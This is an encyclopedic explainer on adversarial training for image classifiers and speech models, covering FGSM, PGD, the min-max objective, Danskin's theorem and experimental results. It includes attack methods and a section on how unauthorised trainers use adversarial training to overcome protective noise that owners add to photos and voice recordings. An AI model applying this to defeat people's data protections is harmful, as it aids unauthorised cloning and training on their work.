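# Adversarial training: how models are trained on worst-case perturbations, and how attackers use it against protected speech

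## What adversarial training does

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to handle deliberately altered inputs. At each step, the trainer looks for a small change to each input that makes the model's output worse, then trains the model to give the right output despite the change. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, which a faint pattern laid over a photograph can fool. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still describes it as the most effective practical way to make a neural network resist such changes. Since 2021, researchers have also studied its use against data protection. People who publish photographs or voice recordings can add noise that spoils the files as training data, and someone who wants to train on them anyway can try adversarial training to overcome the noise.

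### Loss and gradients

A neural network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, determine its output for each input. The loss is a number that measures how wrong that output is on one example. When a classifier is shown a picture of a pig, the loss is close to zero if the model gives "pig" nearly all the probability, and large if it gives most of the probability to other labels. A speech generator has no correct label to predict, so its loss compares sounds instead. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool that protects recordings against voice cloning, uses the distance between the spectrograms of the generated and real speech, which record how strong each frequency is at each moment.

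Standard training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters. To know which way to adjust them, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The whole list points in the direction of fastest increase, as Pardo (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, explains for beginners, so the program takes a small step the opposite way:

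$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. A training run consists of many thousands of these steps, each on a new small batch of examples.

*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack as the same optimisation used in training with the roles swapped, so that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes to raise the loss. The gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, and its sign shows whether increasing or decreasing that value raises the loss. An attacker who can compute this gradient therefore knows which way to change each value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes these changes in a single step. In an example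 from Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier gives a photograph 91% for "pig". When a noise pattern scaled down to 0.005 is added, the same classifier gives 99% for "airliner", though a person sees no difference.

Small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's output. The simplest case is a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the attacker shifts each value by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign. The shifts all push the total the same way, moving it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by less than 0.2. Neural networks are not linear, but many behave roughly linearly over short distances, which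 is one proposed explanation for their vulnerability to small perturbations. This explanation also fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that random noise rarely fools a classifier, while noise along the gradient routinely does.

Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can compute it on a substitute model instead, and the resulting perturbations often also work against the target model, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025).

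### How large a change

The change added to an input is a perturbation, written $\delta$, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ caps its size. The usual cap applies to each input value separately:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. Digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps. If the model classifies $x$ correctly and $x'$ wrongly, $x'$ is an adversarial example.

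Adversarial training assumes that $x'$ has the same correct label as $x$. If it doesn't, the model is trained on a false label. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

A radius well below 0.5 already allows changes that alter what a person reads. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). When they limited the number of pixels changed, they turned a "3" into a "5" by altering 20 pixels. When they instead limited how much each pixel could change, the changes they made by hand switched the human label in 26% of attempts at a radius of 0.3 and in 88% at 0.4. They then tested a model whose makers had proved that, for 87% of test images, no change within 0.4 could move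 it off the original label. On the handmade images, this model agreed with the human labellers 12% of the time. The proof was correct, so the model kept answering "3" when the image had become a "5". An earlier paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), concludes that researchers should set the radius with care.

Even a carefully chosen radius is a compromise, because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph, changed by the same overall amount. In one, a pineapple replaces the bird. In the other, random noise is added, but the bird is still plain to see. A radius small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes plenty of harmless noise, and the model may still fail on that noise. The same paper proves that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard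 to construct as a perfect classifier. A radius of 8/255 is fairly safe for ordinary photographs, since people still recognise what is in the picture.

### The training loop

With a radius chosen, the procedure that Mądry and colleagues set out is short:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Holding the parameters fixed, search for a perturbation of each input, within the radius, that raises the loss as far as possible.
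3. Update the parameters so as to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, keeping the original labels.

The steps then repeat with the next batch. Step 2 has to find new perturbations each time because step 3 has changed the model, and the previous ones may no longer do much harm. This search makes adversarial training slower than standard training, which consists of steps 1 and 3 on unmodified inputs. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the allowed radius after each one.

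Among familiar techniques, adversarial training is closest to data augmentation, in which a trainer rotates, crops or recolours images at random so that the model sees more variety. Adversarial training instead uses changes chosen to cause errors. As the arithmetic above shows, random noise and chosen noise have very different effects, so a model can become steady under random noise and still be easy to fool.

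Variants of adversarial training differ in whether they also train on unaltered inputs. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the goal as classifying both unaltered and perturbed inputs correctly, and many variants include a loss term for each.

### What success looks like

Adversarial training aims to make the model give the same correct output on every input within the radius of a real one. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with standard training, which requires correct outputs only at the observed points. The training loop approximates this aim, because in each round it uses one perturbation per input, the worst that the search found, out of an astronomically large number of allowed ones. If the search is weak, the model learns to withstand weak perturbations, and a better search may still find one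 that causes an error.

Researchers therefore report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated radius. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives both for a mid-sized network trained at several radii at once, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

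| Radius | 0 (clean) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.08% | 86.44% | 80.44% | 66.69% | 43.45% |

Robustness is a matter of degree, so a robust accuracy figure means very little without its perturbation radius. At a radius of 8/255, this model fails on more than half of the test photographs, even though it comes from research aimed at improving robustness.

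Robust accuracy is also an average. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a score of 90% at 4/255 doesn't show which inputs are easiest to attack. To find weak spots, they took training images close to the border between two classes, switched each label to the other class, and trained a model adversarially with these mislabelled images making up 1% of the data. They then searched for perturbations within 8/255 that would restore the original label. The search succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the model had learned, while a conventional attack on ordinary images succeeded on 36.82%. This suggests that the protection is very uneven from one input to the next, but the higher figure doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in use, because Jung and Szyller chose borderline images and trained the model on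 wrong labels for them.

### When the attacker is the one training

In the cases so far, an attacker alters an input to a finished model, whose developer has already used adversarial training as a defence. NIST calls this evasion. Someone can also add a perturbation to the training data before the model is trained. NIST classifies this as poisoning, which suggests sabotage, but the person adding the perturbation may simply own the data.

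*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reviews this protective use for images. A data owner adds a faint perturbation to photographs before posting them. If someone trains a model on them without permission, the model does well on the training set but badly on clean photographs, because it has learned from the noise instead of the content. Some of these methods choose noise that lowers the loss, so that each example leaves little error for the model to learn from. Researchers call data treated this way unlearnable examples.

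The trainer can use adversarial training against the protection by adding perturbations that push the loss back up. A model that has to stay correct under those perturbations can no longer rely on a pattern faint enough for them to drown out. In one of Hapuarachchi and Xiong's tests, a network trained adversarially on protected photographs reached 83.41% accuracy, compared with roughly 85% for training on clean ones. Other protective schemes held up much better against adversarial training.

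Papers differ on which side they call the attacker. Hapuarachchi and Xiong call the owner's protective noise an "attack" because it makes a model fail. Zhang and colleagues, writing about voices, call the person who clones the voice the adversary and the person protecting it the defender. The terms "data owner" and "unauthorised trainer" avoid this confusion. The defensive radius, $\rho_u$, caps the size of the owner's protective perturbation, and the training radius, $\rho_a$, caps the size of the perturbation that the trainer adds on top.

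The owner's noise has to be faint because people will look at the photograph or listen to the recording. Nobody needs to hear the noise the trainer adds, so it can be as large as the model can tolerate while still learning the right voice. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier protections weaken badly once the training radius exceeds the defensive one, and an unauthorised trainer is free to try a larger radius.

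### Three meanings of one phrase

Papers on speech also use "adversarial training" for two other procedures, so a search for the phrase will return all three.

"Adversarial training" can also mean training generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A generator network produces speech while a discriminator network learns to tell it from real recordings, and each improves against the other. The adversary is the discriminator, and no one perturbs the inputs. Mądry and colleagues warn their students against confusing this with training on worst-case perturbations. The warning is still needed because Zhao and colleagues list, among the applications of adversarial training, a text-to-speech system that uses large speech models as discriminators, which is the GAN sense. *SafeSpeech* uses the term in both senses. Its "adversarial training loss" is one of eight terms in the loss of an ordinary speech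 generator, while its later experiments with "adversarial training" concern a voice cloner trying to defeat the protection.

*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) uses "adversarial training" in the other sense, for making protective noise. The procedure adjusts a perturbation over many rounds until a speaker encoder, the part of a cloning system that extracts a voice's identity, matches the recording to a different speaker. Only the noise changes, not the encoder's parameters, so the result is a protected recording rather than a new model. Here the term describes the data owner's side of the contest, while in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it describes the opposing side. The quickest way to tell the procedures apart is to check what the optimiser updates: a model's parameters on perturbed inputs, two competing networks, or the perturbation alone.

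## 2013 to 2016: the first adversarial examples and one-step training

Training on worst-case perturbations grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that deep networks, by then the best image classifiers, could classify a photograph correctly and then get it wrong after a change too small for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Attacks on simpler models were older. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email while keeping it readable.

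### The search of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would move an image $x$ into a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ gives the network's label, $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the researchers minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label $t$, using a general-purpose optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS. They adjusted the weighting until the label changed.

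The search succeeded on every image tested, for every network. Some of the networks classified MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced these networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right.

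The perturbations also worked on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on two halves of the MNIST training images. They took perturbations computed on a network trained on the first half, enlarged them to a typical size of 0.1, and tried them on a network trained on the second half. That network misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. So the weakness couldn't simply be an accident of one training run or one set of images.

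"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) gave no firm explanation for adversarial examples. It suggested that they might be like the rational numbers among the reals, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet found near almost every image.

In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form of adversarial training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data. A small network trained this way had an error below 1.2% on unperturbed test digits, compared with 1.6% for ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The network improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of its inner layers. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary digits rather than security, and the L-BFGS search was too slow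 for wider use.

### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples work because deep networks are too linear, so tiny changes add up, as in the earlier example with 3,072 values. Designers had chosen near-linear components because they make networks easier to train. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

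This also explained why perturbations transfer between networks. If the loss rises roughly in a straight line, a perturbation only has to point broadly along the gradient, and networks trained for the same task tend to have similar gradients. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step along the gradient's sign, the class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the digit stayed misclassified over a wide range, which suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than scattered points.

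Later evidence supports part of the theory. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves its title's claim by showing that such networks behave almost linearly over large regions, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to more layers. Both proofs concern untrained networks with random weights. For trained networks, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This rules out the strict version of the theory, in which an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region. It doesn't rule out a rough version, since an attack needs only an approximately correct direction.

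Researchers still don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can exploit the interference between them. In small artificial models, they showed that more overlap makes a model easier to attack and that adversarial training reduces the overlap. In real networks, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces overlap, and only indirectly.

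### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Whatever its standing as a theory, the linear view gave Goodfellow and colleagues a fast attack. Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible. Since the radius caps each $\delta_i$ separately, the attacker can choose each one on its own. The product $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$. Doing this for every value gives FGSM:

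$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The loss rises by approximately $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. Only the gradient's sign matters in choosing the perturbation, because the same cap applies to each pixel separately. Moving a pixel to its limit raises the loss even if its gradient is tiny, and doesn't reduce how far the other pixels can move. The method needs one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needs many. In the best-known demonstration, a network labeled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a perturbation of 0.007 per value. Zhao and colleagues reproduce these figures in their survey.

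### A worked example

A logistic classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the score $s$, and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Its loss is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is the correct label. In this example, the weights are $(2, -1, 0.5)$ with no bias (a constant added to the score), the input is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.4)$ with label $+1$, and the perturbation radius is 0.2.

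| | First value | Second value | Third value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Original input | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Perturbation | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Perturbed input | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so they move each value against the sign of its weight. The score falls by the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7, to −0.1. The prediction flips to $-1$, and the loss rises from about 0.44 to 0.74.

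No other perturbation within the radius does more damage. For any $\delta$ with values between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$,

$$y\,w^\top(x+\delta) \;\ge\; y\,w^\top x - \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

because each value can shift the score by at most $\epsilon|w_i|$. The FGSM perturbation reaches this bound exactly, and the loss is highest where $ys$ is lowest. The linear approximation does misjudge the loss itself, predicting 0.69 instead of 0.74, because the loss curves upwards. It still picks the right perturbation. For a deep network there is no such guarantee, since the gradient can change direction within the radius.

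Goodfellow and colleagues used the exact formula to see what adversarial training does to a linear model. With a bias $b$ included, it minimises the average of

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\epsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i| - y(w^\top x+b)\big)\Big)$$

In other words, the model has to classify each example correctly by a margin of at least $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. This discourages large weights, but unlike an ordinary penalty on weight size, the effect fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, FGSM with a radius of 0.25 raised a standard logistic classifier's error from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that only networks with hidden layers have the flexibility to resist such attacks.

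### Training on FGSM examples

For deep networks, they trained on a mixture of the clean and perturbed loss:

$$\tilde L(\theta,x,y) = \alpha L(\theta,x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(\theta,\,x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\,y\big)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, their first guess. On MNIST with a radius of 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean examples also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. Training with random changes of the same size instead left the error on FGSM examples at 86.2%.

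When the adversarially trained network misclassified an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Perturbations computed on the original network caused 19.6% error on the trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from perturbations computed on the trained network itself. An attacker who knows a network's parameters ought to do at least as well as one who doesn't, so FGSM was probably no longer finding the worst perturbations.

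### ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended one-step training from MNIST's small, nearly black-and-white digits to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a Google network, on 50 machines with 32 images each. In each batch, they perturbed half the images and gave those images about 23% of the weight in the loss. They drew a new radius for each image, up to 16/255, because networks trained at one fixed radius resisted only perturbations of that radius.

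For most of this work they replaced FGSM with a similar attack that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. They tested the resulting network against this attack and against a version that repeats it in small steps. The accuracies count only the network's first answer, and the clean figures differ slightly because the second pair of rows comes from an earlier point in training.

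| Training | Test attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One-step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Adversarial | One-step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Standard | Multi-step | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | Multi-step | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to one-step attacks, and a deeper network did slightly better, but the training barely helped against multi-step attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell a little, whereas on MNIST it had risen. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that training on perturbations reduces overfitting, which helps when a network has memorised its training data but hurts when it still fits the data poorly, as on ImageNet.

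### Label leaking

A network trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean photographs correctly, and 88.7% of those perturbed at a radius of 8/255. Since the perturbations made the network more accurate, FGSM was clearly not finding the worst cases.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In the logistic classifier, the perturbation is $(-0.2, +0.2, -0.2)$ for every input labelled $+1$, and the signs are flipped for every input labelled $-1$, so the perturbation alone reveals the label. A linear classifier can't use this information, because the perturbation always moves its score toward the wrong label. In a deep network the perturbations vary more from image to image, but one step still produces patterns regular enough for the network to learn which class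 they go with. The network can use these patterns at test time too, because FGSM again computes the perturbation from the correct label.

The effect disappeared when they used multi-step attacks, whose perturbations are less predictable, or one-step attacks that didn't use the correct label. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM and recommended replacing the correct label with the network's own prediction. They also went back to Goodfellow's MNIST network and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

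Label information in the perturbations may not be the whole cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same jump in accuracy without using correct labels to make the perturbations. It attributes the jump to one-step training bending the loss around each image, so that at some radii a step along the gradient lowers the loss. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the problem also affects a later one-step method. Their final network, tested on CIFAR-10, scored 76.62% under FGSM and zero under PGD. They attribute this to class-revealing patterns in the perturbations, much like those in unlearnable examples.

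### Doubts about one-step training

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues still considered adversarial training the most secure defence known, and it lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. They had tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and produced no robustness, and they thought much larger networks might be necessary. They also had a reason to worry less about multi-step attacks, whose examples were less likely to fool a second network. At a radius of 16/255, more than half of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception network also fooled another, separately trained one, compared with about 14% for the multi-step version of their least-likely-class attack. An attacker without access to the parameters would therefore do better with one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist.

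Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested that reasoning on the same ImageNet network and found it too optimistic. One-step perturbations computed on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, but those computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. Adding a small random step before the gradient step, while keeping the total change within the same radius of 16/256, raised the error rate to 64.8%.

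Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can lower its one-step training loss equally well in two ways. It can become robust, or it can develop sharp bends in its loss close to each image, so that the gradient there points the wrong way and the attack produces weak perturbations. Perturbations computed on the trained network were weak even against other networks, which fits the second possibility. Some of the protection was real, since the worst transferred attack caused 40.8% error, compared with 51.2% for a network with standard training. They reduced that figure to about 34% by taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training couldn't distort. Multi-step attacks computed on the trained network itself still broke it.

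One-step training can work at small radii. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that FGSM produces nearly the same perturbations as PGD at these radii, where the loss is often close to linear. At large radii, their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD, so they trained on PGD, the multi-step attack, instead.

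## 2017 and 2018: adversarial training as a min-max problem

Earlier work on adversarial training started from a particular attack and trained networks to resist it. Mądry and colleagues first defined what a robust network should achieve against every allowed perturbation, then looked for an attack strong enough to train such a network.

### The objective

Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example's loss with the largest loss that any perturbation within the radius can cause:

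$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation of $x$ while the parameters are fixed. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the whole population of inputs and labels, which a trainer can only approximate with a training set. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that make the average worst-case loss as small as possible. Suppose one choice of parameters gives an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 3.0 on the worst perturbed ones, and another gives 0.4 and 0.9. The min-max objective favours the second choice because its worst-case loss is lower, even though standard training would favour the first.

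The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can fit the perturbation to the finished parameters. A network that does well on this objective therefore doesn't depend on keeping its parameters secret.

Min-max formulations are much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues credit the statistician Abraham Wald, who published papers in 1939 and 1945 on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Researchers in robust optimisation had also worked on similar problems for decades. In 2015, Huang and colleagues described adversarial training as a min-max problem, as did Shaham and colleagues. Both groups expected the inner maximum to be hard to find and settled for one-step approximations such as FGSM. Mądry's group argued that a multi-step search could approximate the maximum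 well enough.

### Projected gradient descent

That search was PGD, which repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that returns the image to the allowed range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2 on the colour scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 100 can therefore end up between 92 and 108.

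The search starts at a random point in that range, say 105. If it always started at the original image, the network could learn a loss surface that is nearly flat at that point but steep close by, according to the tutorial chapter. The gradient there would then be a poor guide for the search, much as it was in the networks trained on one-step attacks in the previous section.

If the gradient for this value is positive, PGD adds 2, raising the value from 105 to 107. It then computes a new gradient at the changed image, so it can follow bends in the loss that a single FGSM step would miss.

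Another upward step would take the value to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. The radius caps the change to each value separately, so projection just clips each value to its own limits. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, which is enough to reach either limit from most starting points.

### The full algorithm

With these settings, the basic training loop looks like this on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
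2. Move each image to a random starting point within 8 of the original values.
3. Holding the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every colour value by 2 in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value to within 8 of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the images have taken seven steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters on the final perturbed images, using the original labels, and average it over the batch.
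7. Move the parameters a small step against that gradient, then return to step 1 with a new batch.

Each batch needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update, compared with one in standard training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it is used. They trained only on perturbed images, though according to the tutorial chapter, including some of the standard loss tends to improve clean accuracy slightly.

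### Danskin's theorem

Steps 6 and 7 need some justification because each update can change which perturbation is the worst, so lowering the loss on the previous one might not lower the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem, from 1966, gives conditions under which the update is correct. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one example, $\max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, and the gradient with respect to the parameters varies continuously, then

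$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The trainer can find the worst perturbation, treat it as a constant, and compute the gradient as usual. This works because, for a small enough parameter step, the attacker's gain from readjusting the perturbation is negligible compared with the size of the step.

We can check this with the logistic classifier from the previous section, because its worst-case loss has an exact formula. Its weights were $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and its worst perturbed input was $(0.1, 0.4, 0.2)$. Differentiating the exact formula with respect to the weights gives $-0.525 \times (0.1, 0.4, 0.2)$. Differentiating the ordinary loss at the perturbed input, with the perturbation held constant, gives the same result.

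Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. Both create points where the gradient of the loss jumps. PGD also finds only a local maximum, and several perturbations may produce the same maximum loss.

Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks take up so little of the parameter space that training would almost never land on one. For cases where PGD finds only a local maximum, they applied the theorem to a smaller region in which that perturbation is the worst, so that the update makes progress at least against the attacks in that region. In a corollary, they stated that when several perturbations tie for the worst, the gradient at any of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

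The corollary is false, as Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. One of them, Volkan Cevher, gives a simple counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\theta\delta$, where $\delta$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is $|\theta|$, which is smallest at $\theta = 0$. At that point every $\delta$ gives a loss of zero, so the trainer can pick any of them. If it picks $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1 and the update makes $\theta$ negative. The worst case is then $\delta = -1$, and the worst-case loss has gone up, however small the step was. The mistake in the original proof was to infer that moving against the gradient must lower the worst-case loss because moving along it raises that loss, when at a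 kink such as $\theta = 0$ both moves can raise it.

Near-ties seem common in real networks, though exact ties may be rare. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points reach clearly different perturbations of the same image, with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues designed an update based on a correct reading of the theorem. With this update, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

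Other theoretical results are also partial. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) analyses convergence when the attack is only approximately the worst, but assumes that the gradients change smoothly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that trainers usually stop the inner search early, and that a poor solution can send the parameter update in a misleading direction. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that even for a linear classifier, the process may never converge if attacker and trainer take turns making their best reply to each other. Danskin's theorem is therefore a good reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works is experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily during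 training.

### 100,000 restarts

A falling loss on PGD examples is weak evidence of robustness if PGD misses much worse perturbations. As the perturbation varies, a deep network's loss has many peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started it from 100,000 random points within the radius of each image and let it run until the loss stopped rising.

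The final losses for each image fell in a narrow band, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both standard and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the radius. The loss dipped along a straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An image therefore has many very different harmful perturbations, and almost any of them can be used for training.

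From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse perturbations than PGD. If so, a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such attacks, which they called first-order attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system needs to be secure only against attackers with realistic computing power.

The experiment can't rule out a narrow, much higher peak somewhere, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and 100,000 starting points barely sample a space with that many dimensions. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label, because a slightly better perturbation is enough to change the label of an image that is close to being misclassified. On their MNIST network, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%.

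### Larger networks, and the failure of one-step training

Even a perfect search for the worst perturbation won't produce a robust network if the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues explain this with a picture of points from two classes that a straight line can separate. Around each point is a box containing all its allowed perturbations. A robust boundary must separate the boxes as well as the points, which may take a much more complicated curve.

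On MNIST they began with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. The small networks became accurate with standard training but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. Kurakin and colleagues' guess that multi-step training needed larger networks was therefore at least partly right.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a residual network, a standard design for image classification, with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The perturbation radius was 8/255 throughout.

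| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
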